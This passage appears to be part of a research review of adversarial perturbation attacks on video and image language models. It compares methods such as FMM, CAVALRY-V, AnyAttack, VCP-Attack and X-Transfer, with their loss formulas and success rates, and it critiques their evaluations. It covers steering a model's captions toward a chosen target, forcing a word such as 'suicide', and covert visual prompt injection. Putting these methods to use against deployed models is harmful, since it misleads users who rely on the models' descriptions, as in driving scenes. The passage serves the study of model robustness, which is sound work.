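| Surrogates for attacking VideoChat | Video-ChatGPT | Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Video-LLaMA |
| Frames perturbed | All | 30 percent, chosen by flow |
| PGD steps | 1,000 | 50 |
| Dataset | ActivityNet-200 | MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Language model in VideoChat | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B |
| VideoChat's clean accuracy, percent | 35 | 60.24 and 38.92 |
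| Accuracy after transfer, percent | 8 | 60.20 to 60.75 and 39.24 to 39.71 |

The two groups' results differ even in white-box tests, before any transfer. Both ran FMM on VideoChat with questions from MSVD-QA. Accuracy fell from 70 to 12 percent in one group's test, but only from 60.24 to 59.91 percent in Huang and colleagues' test. Because Huang and colleagues' version hardly affected the model it was made for, its failure on other models is weak evidence of how well FMM transfers at full strength.

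Frame coverage probably explains most of this white-box gap. Vanilla also used 50 steps, but it perturbs every frame the surrogate reads, and it lowered VideoChat's accuracy to 23.81 percent. A strong white-box attack therefore doesn't need 1,000 steps.

But covering more of the video did not make the perturbations transfer. Vanilla perturbations computed on the other three models lowered VideoChat's accuracy on MSVD-QA by at most 1.2 points. Copying the Video-LLaMA perturbations across the whole video raised the attack success rate on VideoChat only from 15.10 to 17.50 percent, against a noise floor of 13.49 percent.

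The number of steps is a less likely explanation. More steps should strengthen the attack on the surrogate, but they can also fit the perturbation more closely to that model, as happened with the image transformers in the work on video classifiers. Huang and colleagues found that gains taper off after 50 steps for I2V-MLLM, but this may not hold for FMM.

Video-ChatGPT might be an unusually good surrogate because only averaging and a linear layer connect its CLIP encoder to the language model, so an attack on it has few other components to overfit to. Yet when Huang and colleagues attacked the same type of CLIP encoder directly with I2V, VideoChat's accuracy fell only to 49.57 percent on MSVD-QA and hardly changed on MSRVTT-QA. A good surrogate could explain some transfer, but it would still be surprising for an attack to keep 93 percent of its white-box effect.

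The choice of judge can't explain the conflict, because GPT-4 also recorded a large drop in the transfer test, from 28 to 10 percent. The dataset may contribute, since VideoChat's results on ActivityNet-200 are unstable enough for noise to raise them by 12 points. Even so, 8 percent is lower than the 16 percent VideoChat scored on black videos.

Li and colleagues report an average pixel change of 2 for the transferred videos. This matches the perturbations computed on VideoChat, but those computed on Video-ChatGPT averaged 8 when every frame was perturbed on the same dataset. The accuracy and wording scores are also nearly identical to those of the white-box attack on VideoChat. Perhaps they measured the change differently or used another run for the transfer test. A mix-up between the two sets of videos would also produce this pattern, though nothing in the paper confirms one.

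Huang and colleagues' results deserve more weight on the general question because they cover several surrogates and two datasets, and include an attack that is strong on its own surrogate. They do not rule out transfer from Video-ChatGPT to VideoChat, which Huang and colleagues did not test. Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment on MSVD-QA, then reducing the coverage to 30 percent and the number of steps to 50, one change at a time, would show which difference matters.

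Huang and colleagues also tested captioning on their perturbed MSVD-QA videos, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the captions from 0 to 100. Their white-box FMM lowered the four victim models' scores by 4 to 11 points. The image-made perturbations of I2V-MLLM, computed on BLIP-2, lowered VideoChat's score from 54.16 to 6.95 and Video-LLaMA's from 51.60 to 3.65. Huang and colleagues did not count how many of these captions were garbled.

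## Steering captions and answers to a chosen target

A targeted attack on the guitar clip succeeds only if the model describes the chosen target, such as a dog running on a beach. The captioning scores above don't measure this, because a caption can score low without matching the target.

### Why a target is harder to reach

Suppose an attack shifts the victim encoder's features by a distance L, and the target's features lie a distance D from the clean ones. If θ is the angle between the shift and the direction of the target, the remaining distance to the target is

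$$\sqrt{L^2+D^2-2LD\cos\theta}.$$

Let L and D both be 10. If the attack works perfectly on the surrogate, θ is 0 and no distance remains. On a victim with a different encoder, the same pixels might shift the features just as far but at 60 degrees to the target direction, which leaves them still 10 away from the target. This shift is as good as any other of its size for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack has made no progress.

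*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports how often each attack on still images fools the model and how often it reaches the target. Against UniDiffuser, an earlier method called M-Attack fooled the model with 73.3 percent of images but reached the target with only 23.1 percent. In five further comparisons, M-Attack fooled the model with 30 to 40 percent of images and reached the target with 4 to 11 percent.

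A target can also help a perturbation transfer between encoders. Encoders trained on images and captions should all place pictures of dogs near one another, whereas the direction "away from a guitarist" may differ between them. Some targets are probably easier than others. The attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) first queries a model to estimate which parts of the target's meaning it accepts most readily.

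### What counts as reaching the target

Papers use "targeted" for several goals, and an attack can achieve one without achieving the others.

| Goal | Example for the guitar clip | Success test | How the test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of another video | The model describes a dog running on a beach, in any words | A judge picks the target out of many descriptions, using only the model's answer | With only two options, an unrelated answer can pass by luck |
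| A keyword or claim | The answer says that the man has a weapon | Search for the word, then check that the answer asserts the claim | "He has no weapon" contains the word |
| An exact string | "A dog is running on a beach." | The output matches character for character | A harmless change of wording counts as failure |

Each test also needs the clean video and a video with an untargeted perturbation as controls. Without the second control, an attack that merely disrupts the model's output may be mistaken for one that steers it.

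An exact string is the hardest goal because every word has to be right. If the model samples its words and gives each of the seven words in the example a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole sentence only 48 percent of the time. An attack on the encoder alone cannot directly control wording because the optimisation does not involve the language model. *VisInject* (2026) makes this point about AnyAttack, a method described below, which can aim at any target image but has no built-in way to encode a chosen phrase.

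### FMM's targeted version

Li and colleagues turn their FMM attack into a targeted one by replacing the clean video in its two feature losses with a target video V_t, and minimising the distances instead of maximising them:

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\lVert m_i\delta_i\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(V_t),f(V+m\delta)\big)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(q,V_t),h(q,V+m\delta)\big).$$

The attacker takes the target video from a dataset of captioned videos and runs it through the victim model, so the attack is white-box. The last term specifies the hidden state that the model would have if someone asked it question q about the target video. Li and colleagues describe the goal as a "targeted sequence", but the formula contains no chosen text. The attack steers the model toward the meaning of the target video, in whatever words the model would have used about that video.

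Leaving frames clean should weaken a targeted attack more than an untargeted one. If the attack perturbs a fifth of the frames and the model averages over all frames, the perturbed frames' features have to move five times the distance to the target to bring the average there. The attack can't change Video-ChatGPT's separate vectors for the clean frames, so they still encode a man with a guitar.

The only evidence for the targeted version is one illustrated example, in which the answer to the perturbed video closely resembles the answer to the target video and differs from the answer to the clean one, although the clean and target videos are unrelated. None of the tables gives a targeted success rate. The main text refers to the appendix for more analysis, but the appendix has no targeted results either, and its transfer test on VideoChat measures only how far the answers fall short of the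 correct ones. The example shows that steering is possible with the victim model's own gradients, but not how often it works, because the number of attempts is unknown.

### Targeted attacks on video since 2025

The closest later work is *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026). It tests attacks meant to replace the meaning of an image or video with that of another, at perturbation budgets of 4 or less, compared with the usual 16. The main experiments use Qwen3-VL and compare an attack called TokRA with two others at five budgets. They produced 1,920 perturbed videos, which works out at 128 source-target pairs for each combination of method and budget.

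TokRA requires each visual token of the source to have a counterpart in the target, so the researchers resize each target to the resolution that the model's preprocessor gives the source and convert the videos to a common frame rate and length. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim model samples and resizes frames couldn't rely on this match. The researchers also test a second encoder, but they run TokRA directly on Qwen2.5-VL, so this doesn't test transfer.

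Its success test is much harder to inflate than one based on a single caption. The researchers ask the model four separate questions about each perturbed input, and a language model judges the answers. A strict success rate combines the results of several questions. If an attack passed each of four questions 80 percent of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 41 percent of the time.

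VidDoS, the white-box patch attack, comes closer to the exact-string goal because Tang and colleagues train the patch towards its target text token by token, weighting each position separately. But they measure the output's length and how long it takes to generate, so the attack can succeed by these measures without the model printing the target text word for word.

The attacks that transfer to video models, such as I2V-MLLM by Huang and colleagues and CAVALRY-V by Zhang and colleagues, are untargeted. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have computed a targeted perturbation on an image model alone and tested it on a video language model.

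In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compute one perturbation that sends different inputs to different outputs of the attacker's choice, with self-driving cars and robots in mind. Using a single frame, it reached a 66 percent success rate over five targets against Qwen. This is still evidence about images rather than video, because a single frame involves no sampling or averaging over time.

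### AnyAttack

Most targeted attacks optimise a new perturbation for each image. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, instead train a network F that turns any target image x into a perturbation. They train it so that

$$E\big(x_r+F(E(x))\big)\approx E(x),$$

where E is CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and x_r is an unrelated photograph. After training, adding the pattern for "dog on a beach" to a picture of a guitarist should make the encoder respond as it would to the dog. The network needs no labels, since the target image serves as its own answer. Its training took 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, followed by fine-tuning for the task at hand. The perturbation budget was 16.

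The pattern depends only on the target, not on the image it is added to, so an attacker could add the same pattern to every frame of a video. It then wouldn't matter which frames the victim model sampled.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning the network on CLIP together with two auxiliary encoders. They compared the fine-tuned network with AttackVLM, which uses the same CLIP surrogate, and with two attacks on image classifiers that they adapted to match a target image. The table gives the better result from AttackVLM's two versions and the best result from the adapted attacks. CIDEr compares the victim's caption with the captions of the target image, so a higher score here means a more successful attack.

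| Victim and measure | AttackVLM | Best adapted attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack with auxiliary encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, target caption ranked first, percent | 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| BLIP-2, CIDEr | 3.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| InstructBLIP, CIDEr | 3.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, CIDEr | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, target text judged relevant, percent | 0 | 5 | Not reported | 31 |
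| GPT-4o mini, target text judged relevant, percent | 2 | 28 | Not reported | 38 |

AnyAttack does worse than the best adapted attack on all four open victim models unless it uses its auxiliary encoders, though it is slightly ahead without them on an average over several retrieval measures. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from using several surrogates, which the other attacks in the comparison did not do in the same way.

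The first two rows matter most for video, because several video language models use these two victims' encoders. Against CLIP ViT-L/14, the target's caption ranked first 12 percent of the time and in the top ten 47.4 percent of the time, so the attacked images clearly convey some of the target's meaning. But few of the attacked captions can have described the target well. BLIP-2's captions scored only 13.3 against the target's, and even AttackVLM, which hardly works, scores 3.6. By comparison, MiniGPT-4's captions of clean photographs scored 96.7 in tests by Mei and colleagues, though with a different setup.

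The test on commercial models is more lenient. Zhang, Ye and colleagues showed each model 100 perturbed images with the text describing the target, and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. Either of the first two answers counted as success. AttackVLM's scores of 0 and 2 suggest that the models rarely rate an unrelated text as relevant, so the scores of 31 and 38 reflect real influence. However, getting a model to rate a text as partially relevant is much easier than getting it to produce that text unprompted.

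### VCP-Attack

Later attacks on still images have much higher reported success rates. *VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, CVPR 2026) reports an average of 94.2 percent on seven open models and 83.1 percent on three commercial ones, including 95.6 percent on GPT-4o. The task was captioning, and the perturbation budget was again 16.

The attack uses a set of target images instead of a single one. If the original picture shows a zebra and the target is a cockatoo, the attacker collects 50 pictures of cockatoos and 50 of zebras. Eight CLIP-type encoders turn them all into feature vectors. The attack then moves the perturbed image's features towards those of the cockatoo pictures and away from those of the zebra pictures they most resemble. It measures similarity only along the ten directions in which the features vary most, and recomputes these directions every ten steps.

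Those main directions are similar across the surrogates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two encoders' top ten directions averaged 0.60, compared with 0.01 for random directions. This supports the idea that targets give encoders something in common, but the evidence is limited because all eight encoders belong to the CLIP family. Better evidence is that the attack succeeded on 90 to 95 percent of images with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a victim model whose custom encoder was not among the surrogates.

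VCP-Attack outperforms earlier methods, but by slightly less than the abstract states. The abstract gives a lead of 23.3 points over the strongest competitor on the open models, which is the lead over FOA-Attack, at an average of 70.94 percent. M-Attack averaged 71.89 percent, so the correct lead is 22.3 points. Some of this lead may come from the number of surrogates. VCP-Attack's average falls to 87.64 percent with four encoders instead of eight, and to 86.21 percent without the push away from the original meaning.

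The success test probably raises all of these rates. A language model reads only the caption and must choose whether it is closer to the source or to the target. The researchers ask twice, swapping the order of the options, and count a success only if the target wins both times. This keeps a preference for the first or second option from producing a success, but the judge cannot answer "neither". If an attack made the captions describe the zebra as a bus, a judge that chose at random would still count a quarter of them as successes, and one that consistently rated buses as closer to cockatoos than to zebras would count all of them.

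In the robustness checks, JPEG compression of the perturbed images lowered the average on the open models from 94.20 to 77.99 percent, and added noise lowered it to 82.40 percent. Most video files also use lossy compression that discards fine detail, so a perturbation saved in one might lose some of its effect before any model reads it.

Success rates for the same attack are hard to compare across papers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack succeeds on 98 percent of images with GPT-5 and 8 percent with Claude-4.0. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports 29.1 percent with GPT-5.4 and 42.8 percent with Claude-4.6. The newer models may be more or less resistant than the older ones, but the tests may also differ. Comparing attacks within the second paper is safer. Its own attack, O-Attack,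 uses the same surrogates as M-Attack in its tests and reaches 77.2 percent with GPT-5.4 and 81.6 percent with Claude-4.6.

### Keywords and whole sentences

Transfer gets harder when the attacker wants the model to produce particular words. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, tried to make models include the word "suicide" when describing 300 ordinary photographs. They computed the perturbations through the surrogate's language model, with a budget of 16 and 1,000 steps of PGD. Their method, TATM, prints random words onto the image during the optimisation so that the perturbation doesn't depend too much on one picture.

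The victims share their surrogate's type of vision encoder, which ought to make transfer easy. No victim used the word on clean images. These are the average success rates in percent:

| Surrogate | Victims | Plain PGD | TATM | TATM, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Eight versions of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 | 16.3 | 48.9 | 44.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Five other LLaVA models | 1.8 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

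The low rates for plain PGD show that a shared encoder isn't enough to transfer a target keyword. When perturbations made on LLaVA-1.5-7B were tested on the 13-billion-parameter version, plain PGD succeeded on 2.3 percent of images and TATM on 10.0 percent. By contrast, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates close to 100 percent for whole target captions on LLaVA, in attacks that appear to use the victim model's own gradients. Whether an attack produces the chosen wording seems to depend on details of the language model that change from one version to the next.

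The last column gives results for 100 rewordings of "describe the image". TATM lost little overall, but its success rate on the two InstructBLIP victims fell from 57.8 to 45.9 percent and from 66.1 to 50.5 percent. InstructBLIP's Q-Former reads the instruction along with the image, so a new wording changes what it extracts from the picture. All of the rewordings still ask for a description, so a question about one detail would be a harder test. *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing attacks easily overfit to a particular model or prompt.

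Cheng and colleagues' second target was the word "unknown". They measured how poorly the answer matched the clean image, which is an untargeted test, and didn't count how often "unknown" appeared.

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a model output a whole target sentence. It succeeded on GPT-4o with 81 percent of images under the looser of two criteria and 74 percent under the stricter one, while AttackVLM and AnyAttack mostly failed to produce the target sentence. Although the goal was a sentence, the attack worked mainly by pulling the image towards a target image. In an ablation on two models, success rates were 27 and 22 percent without the loss that does this, and 75 and 70 percent without the loss that pulls the image towards the target text.

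### A target caption on a video

Suppose an attacker wants a model to caption the guitar clip "A dog is running on a beach" and has used image encoders to compute a perturbation that works well on single frames.

The victim model samples eight of the clip's 300 frames. If the attacker perturbs only the eight frames that a surrogate would sample, a victim that starts sampling a few frames later may miss all of them. The attacker therefore has to perturb the whole clip.

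Suppose a clean frame's features in the victim's encoder are (1, 0), the target's are (0, 1), and the perturbation moves each frame's features to (0.3, 0.8). Each frame then has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the target. If the victim averages the features of eight such frames, the result is still (0.3, 0.8). Pooling doesn't weaken the attack here because all the frames are shifted in the same way toward the same target.

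Partial coverage hurts a targeted attack more. With four perturbed frames and four clean ones, the average is (0.65, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.52 with the target and 0.85 with the clean clip. The features have moved far enough that an untargeted attack might succeed by causing a wrong answer, but the model will probably still mention a man. The clean frames both dilute the target and support a different caption.

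Suppose a user then asks "What colour is the guitar?" Even if the attack has made the clip look exactly like the beach video, the question implies that there is a guitar, so the model may well answer "brown". It would probably give the same answer for the clean clip and for a real video of a dog, so the answer doesn't show whether the attack worked. "Where was this filmed?" is a better test, because the answers for the clean clip and the target video should differ. "Which way is the dog running?" is a harder test, because a perturbation that aims every frame at the same photograph gives the dog no movement. The attacker would need to aim successive frames at successive frames of a real video.

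Researchers could test all of this with existing tools by using VCP-Attack to compute a perturbation for every frame of a clip, giving the perturbed clip to Video-LLaMA and Video-ChatGPT, and asking questions not used in the optimisation. They could then compare the answers with the same models' answers for the target video, the clean clip, and the clip with an untargeted perturbation of the same size.

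## Transfer to newer open and commercial video models

The I2V-MLLM results come from early video language models such as Video-LLaMA and VideoChat. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, CAVALRY-V, on seven newer models, including two commercial ones whose weights are secret. The attack also greatly reduces the computation needed to perturb long videos.

### A network that produces the perturbation

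At 30 frames per second, a six-minute video has 10,800 frames. Running 50 steps of PGD on each would take 540,000 forward-backward passes through the surrogate. CAVALRY-V's trained generator needs only one forward pass per frame. It processes up to 300 frames at once and takes seconds for a video of several minutes.

The generator needs only the frames, so the attacker doesn't have to know the question or the answer.

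Questions and answers are needed only for training. With G for the generator and InternVL-2.5-1B as the surrogate, training maximises

$$0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{sem}+20\,\mathcal{L}_{vis}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

With a_t for the words of the correct answer, the semantic loss described earlier is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sem}=-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(a_t \mid V+G(V),\,Q,\,a_{<t})\big].$$

The visual loss is the squared distance between the surrogate encoder's features for the clean and the perturbed frames:

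$$\mathcal{L}_{vis}=\lVert E(V)-E(V+G(V))\rVert_2^2.$$

The auxiliary loss has the same form, but replaces E with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 image classifier. Zhang and colleagues expect the classifier's smoother features to help the perturbation transfer. This fits Mei and colleagues' finding that perturbations made on robust encoders transfer better, but no experiment in *CAVALRY-V* tests the auxiliary loss separately.

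The generator is trained in three phases, and the first two use only still images. The first phase runs for 1.4 million steps on LAION-400M, with 64 images per step (about 90 million images in total), and treats each image's caption as the correct answer to "Describe what you see in this image". The second phase uses LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of dialogues about images, and the third uses videos from Video-MME.

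In the video phase, each batch contains frames from one video, all with the same question and answer. The generator still processes each frame separately, so it can't coordinate perturbations across frames, and the perturbations are similar only where the frames are.

### Scores on MMBench-Video

Zhang and colleagues perturbed every frame with a budget of 16, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on MMBench-Video on a scale of 0 to 3. The table compares CAVALRY-V with two earlier image attacks, AnyAttack and X-Transfer, and with GCMA, a generator from 2023 that transfers perturbations from images to video models that don't process language. The table omits another image attack, CWA, which never did better than AnyAttack or X-Transfer.

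| Victim model | Clean | GCMA | AnyAttack | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V | Share of clean score lost to CAVALRY-V, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 11.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 13.8 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 8.2 |
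| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 9.6 |

CAVALRY-V produces the lowest score in every row, but it removes only about 10 percent of the clean score on average. The 22.8 percent improvement in the abstract is how much larger these drops are than those from the best earlier attack on each model, not a success rate. On GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, X-Transfer lowers the score by 0.17 and CAVALRY-V by 0.18, an improvement of 5.9 percent. Over all seven models, the best earlier attacks lower the scores by a total of 0.92 and CAVALRY-V by 1.13, which is 22.8 percent more.

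These ratios are sensitive to rounding because the drops are small. The largest improvement is 44.4 percent, on MiniCPM-o-2.6, where the drop grows from 0.09 to 0.13. The table gives scores to only two decimals, so the true improvement could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent.

CAVALRY-V lowers scores by 0.20 on Gemini and 0.18 on GPT-4.1-Mini, compared with an average of 0.15 on the open models. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the commercial models as more robust. CAVALRY-V's improvement over earlier attacks is smallest on these two models because the earlier attacks already worked well there.

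The commercial results are also less certain because the test appears to have only about 300 questions. All the hallucination scores are multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with four questions, and scores in the other categories follow similar patterns. The lead of 0.01 over X-Transfer on GPT-4.1-Mini therefore amounts to about three grade points across the whole test. Gemini's score for mathematical calculation rose from 0.33 to 2.00 under CAVALRY-V, but apparently on three questions. The overall drops of 0.18 and 0.20 correspond to 55 to 60 grade points and are much less likely to be due to chance.

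Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far random noise lowers the scores, but the GCMA results roughly indicate the effect of a weak perturbation. GCMA lowers the open models' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, but Gemini's by 0.11 and GPT-4.1-Mini's by 0.08. Part of the drop in the commercial models' scores may come from sensitivity to any disturbance, or from an unusually good run on the clean videos. CAVALRY-V lowers the scores of Gemini and GPT-4.1-Mini by 0.09 and 0.10 more than GCMA does, and those of the open models by 0.09 to 0.18 more.

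A test with blank videos would also help, because the models can answer some questions from general knowledge. In one example, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly. If a model could score 1.0 on the questions alone, a fall from 1.60 to 1.44 would be a 10 percent loss in the total score but a 27 percent loss in the part that came from the video.

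By comparison, I2V-MLLM removed 52 percent of the older models' accuracy on MSVD-QA. The newer models may be more robust, but the surrogates, questions and grading also differ. I2V-MLLM optimises a new perturbation for every video, which might make it stronger. The comparison of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL and the other six models did not include I2V-MLLM, so testing it on them would be an obvious next experiment.

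### X-Transfer and AnyAttack on video

X-Transfer and AnyAttack are the most direct test of whether image perturbations work on newer video models, because neither used any video. Summed over the seven victim models, X-Transfer lowered scores by 0.89 and AnyAttack by 0.80, which are 79 and 71 percent of CAVALRY-V's total.

X-Transfer is a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all inputs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed it from ImageNet photographs by lowering the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features in many CLIP encoders. Using up to 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so the attack picks a few that the pattern hasn't yet fooled. It ranks encoder i by

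$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where R_i is a running average of the similarity that remains, n_i is how often the attack has used this encoder, and n is the number of selections so far. Suppose n is 1,000. An encoder with an R of 0.6 that the attack has used 50 times gets a rank score of 1.13. One with an R of 0.3 and only 10 uses gets 1.48, so it goes first. The second term keeps the attack from ignoring encoders about which it has little information.

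More surrogates made the pattern transfer better. On nine CLIP encoders not used as surrogates, it removed 48.4 percent of image classification accuracy with one surrogate, 69.2 percent with 16 and 75.6 percent with 64. The ranking rule mattered less than the number of encoders, since 16 surrogates chosen at random still removed 66.9 percent. The type of surrogate also mattered. Patterns computed on vision transformers worked on convolutional encoders, but patterns computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers. I2V's original surrogates were all convolutional, whereas most encoders in video language models are transformers.

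Huang, Erfani and colleagues also tested models that take images as input and whose encoders were not among the surrogates. With 64 surrogates, the attack lowered the CIDEr scores of captions for MSCOCO photographs by 64.1 percent on BLIP-2, 29.6 percent on LLaVA and 28.6 percent on MiniGPT-4. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same vision encoder, so the difference between them must come from later in the model or from how the test scores the captions.

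On the seven video models, X-Transfer removed only 5 to 10 percent of the score. Temporal pooling doesn't seem to be the reason. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on the same models with MME, a benchmark of questions about still images, where it removed 5.5 percent of the total score, compared with 7.8 percent on video. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the attack is weaker on video.

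The comparison with CAVALRY-V may put X-Transfer at a disadvantage. Huang, Erfani and colleagues computed X-Transfer's pattern with a perturbation budget of 12, while CAVALRY-V used 16. Zhang and colleagues don't mention rescaling the released pattern before applying it. If they didn't rescale it, part of CAVALRY-V's lead comes from its larger budget.

AnyAttack may have been at a disadvantage too. Zhang and colleagues made this targeted attack untargeted by giving it random target images. They also scored how consistently each attack's perturbation followed the motion in a video, leaving out X-Transfer and CWA because those repeat fixed patterns across frames. AnyAttack has a score, so its pattern must have changed between frames. In the version that Zhang, Ye and colleagues published, the pattern depends only on the target image, so the target must have changed too. The shifts towards different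 random images probably cancel when a model averages its frames. Using one target for the whole video would be a fairer test.

The consistency measure is

$$1-\frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2},$$

where W moves the previous frame's perturbation along with the optical flow. CAVALRY-V scores 0.84, uniform noise −0.53, AnyAttack −4.07 and GCMA −5.99. The last two are strange. When two patterns have the same length, their difference can be at most twice as long, so the measure can't fall below −1. A score of −4.07 would require the previous frame's pattern to be at least four times as long as the current one, which is hard to explain when both have the same budget. The 0.84 is plausible for a generator that gives similar frames similar patterns, but the measure doesn't predict damage: noise is more consistent than AnyAttack and GCMA by this measure.

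### What the video phase adds

Zhang and colleagues tested what the later phases of training contribute by comparing the full generator with one trained only on LAION-400M. The full generator disrupted every victim model more, but they show this only in a chart, without exact values. Because the LAION-only generator skipped both the image dialogues and the videos, the comparison can't separate their effects. The dialogues could account for most of the gain, since they teach the generator to disrupt answers to many kinds of questions instead of one fixed request for a description. Testing a generator trained on LAION-400M and the dialogues, but not the videos, would show what video adds.

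The generator's results on still images also suggest that it learned little specific to video. On MME, it lowered the seven models' total score by 7.6 percent, close to the 9.9 percent drop on MMBench-Video. It lowered every model's score more than the earlier attacks did, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where X-Transfer was slightly more effective.

The abstract gives CAVALRY-V's average improvement on images as 34.4 percent, but this isn't comparable with the 22.8 percent for video. The image figure is the mean of the seven models' percentages, while the video figure is a ratio of the summed drops. Averaging the percentages gives improvements of 34.4 percent for images and 24.8 percent for video, and using the summed drops gives 31.2 and 22.8 percent.

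Some of the image scores are also inconsistent. MME's total is the sum of its category scores, but for InternVL-2.5, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Video, several printed totals differ from that sum by up to about 45 points. CAVALRY-V leads on these models by only 24 to 47 points. It still leads when the totals are recomputed from the category scores, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

### Within the InternVL family

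InternVL-2.5-8B belongs to the same family as the surrogate, but it may not have the same encoder. If the encoders are the same, perturbations should transfer to it unusually easily.

CAVALRY-V removed 11.8 percent of InternVL-2.5-8B's score, a smaller share than it removed from Qwen2.5-VL or Gemini 2.0 Flash. InternVL may be hard to attack in general, which could hide an advantage from using it as a surrogate. X-Transfer provides a control because its surrogates were CLIP encoders. CAVALRY-V lowered scores by 0.05 more than X-Transfer did on InternVL-2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, by 0.04 more on MiniCPM-o-2.6, and by 0.01 to 0.02 more on the other three models.

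The family relationship therefore doesn't seem to help much. Among the older models, by contrast, BLIP-2 had its best results on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, which use its encoder. The difference may arise because CAVALRY-V's generator has to work on millions of different images and also targets an unrelated ResNet-50, which makes it less able to exploit details of one encoder. The small differences between scores could also hide a modest effect.

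### Driving videos

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) later reported much higher success rates on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, where they attacked models that describe driving scenes. The attack's first stage picks the frames that best match captions of the video, then perturbs the areas where an object detector finds something such as a car. The second stage uses LanguageBind's video encoder to make consecutive frames look less alike, mainly where something moves.

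On videos from the BDD100K dataset, the first stage of the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL in 45 percent of cases, and adding the second stage raised this to 84.2 percent. For Video-LLaVA, the rates were 32.6 and 71 percent. On 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the full attack reached 96.5 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and 83 percent on Video-LLaVA, but only 47.1 percent on Dolphins, a model built for driving.

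These rates depend on a weak measure of success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compare answers by word overlap, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "A car waits at a red light" and "The vehicle is stopped at the traffic signal" describe the same scene but share only "at" out of 12 words, an overlap of 0.08. A harmless change of wording can therefore look like a successful attack, especially if a model gives long answers.

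Video-LLaVA uses LanguageBind's encoder, so it should be the easiest model to attack, yet Qwen2.5-VL has higher success rates in both stages and on both datasets. Qwen2.5-VL may vary its wording more. Having each model describe the clean videos twice, with a small amount of noise added the second time, would show how much overlap is lost without an attack. Until then, the gain from the second stage is better evidence of transfer than the absolute rates, and this gain comes from a video encoder, not an image model.

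### Commercial models released since mid-2025

GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no test of perturbed videos on a commercial model released since mid-2025. The evidence on newer commercial models comes from still images.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests GPT-4.1-Mini, which CAVALRY-V also attacked, and its successor, GPT-5-Mini. In this test, the SGA attack changes both a photograph and its caption, using an older model, ALBEF, as the surrogate. The researchers then ask the victim model whether the photograph and caption match. SGA succeeded in 68.57 percent of cases against GPT-4.1-Mini and 47.44 percent against GPT-5-Mini. Against the smaller GPT-4.1-Nano and GPT-5-Nano, the rates were 69.01 and 32.92 percent, respectively.

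*On Success and Simplicity* takes this as a sign that the GPT-5 models are more robust. That is plausible, but a model that tends to answer "yes, they match" would also look robust in this test. Oddly, the smallest GPT-5 model had the lowest rate. The attack also changes the text, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the pixels. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SGA succeeded in 66.60 percent of cases, but CAVALRY-V lowered the same model's video score by only 13.8 percent. A high success rate on matching pictures to captions is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack would lower a model's score on a video benchmark.

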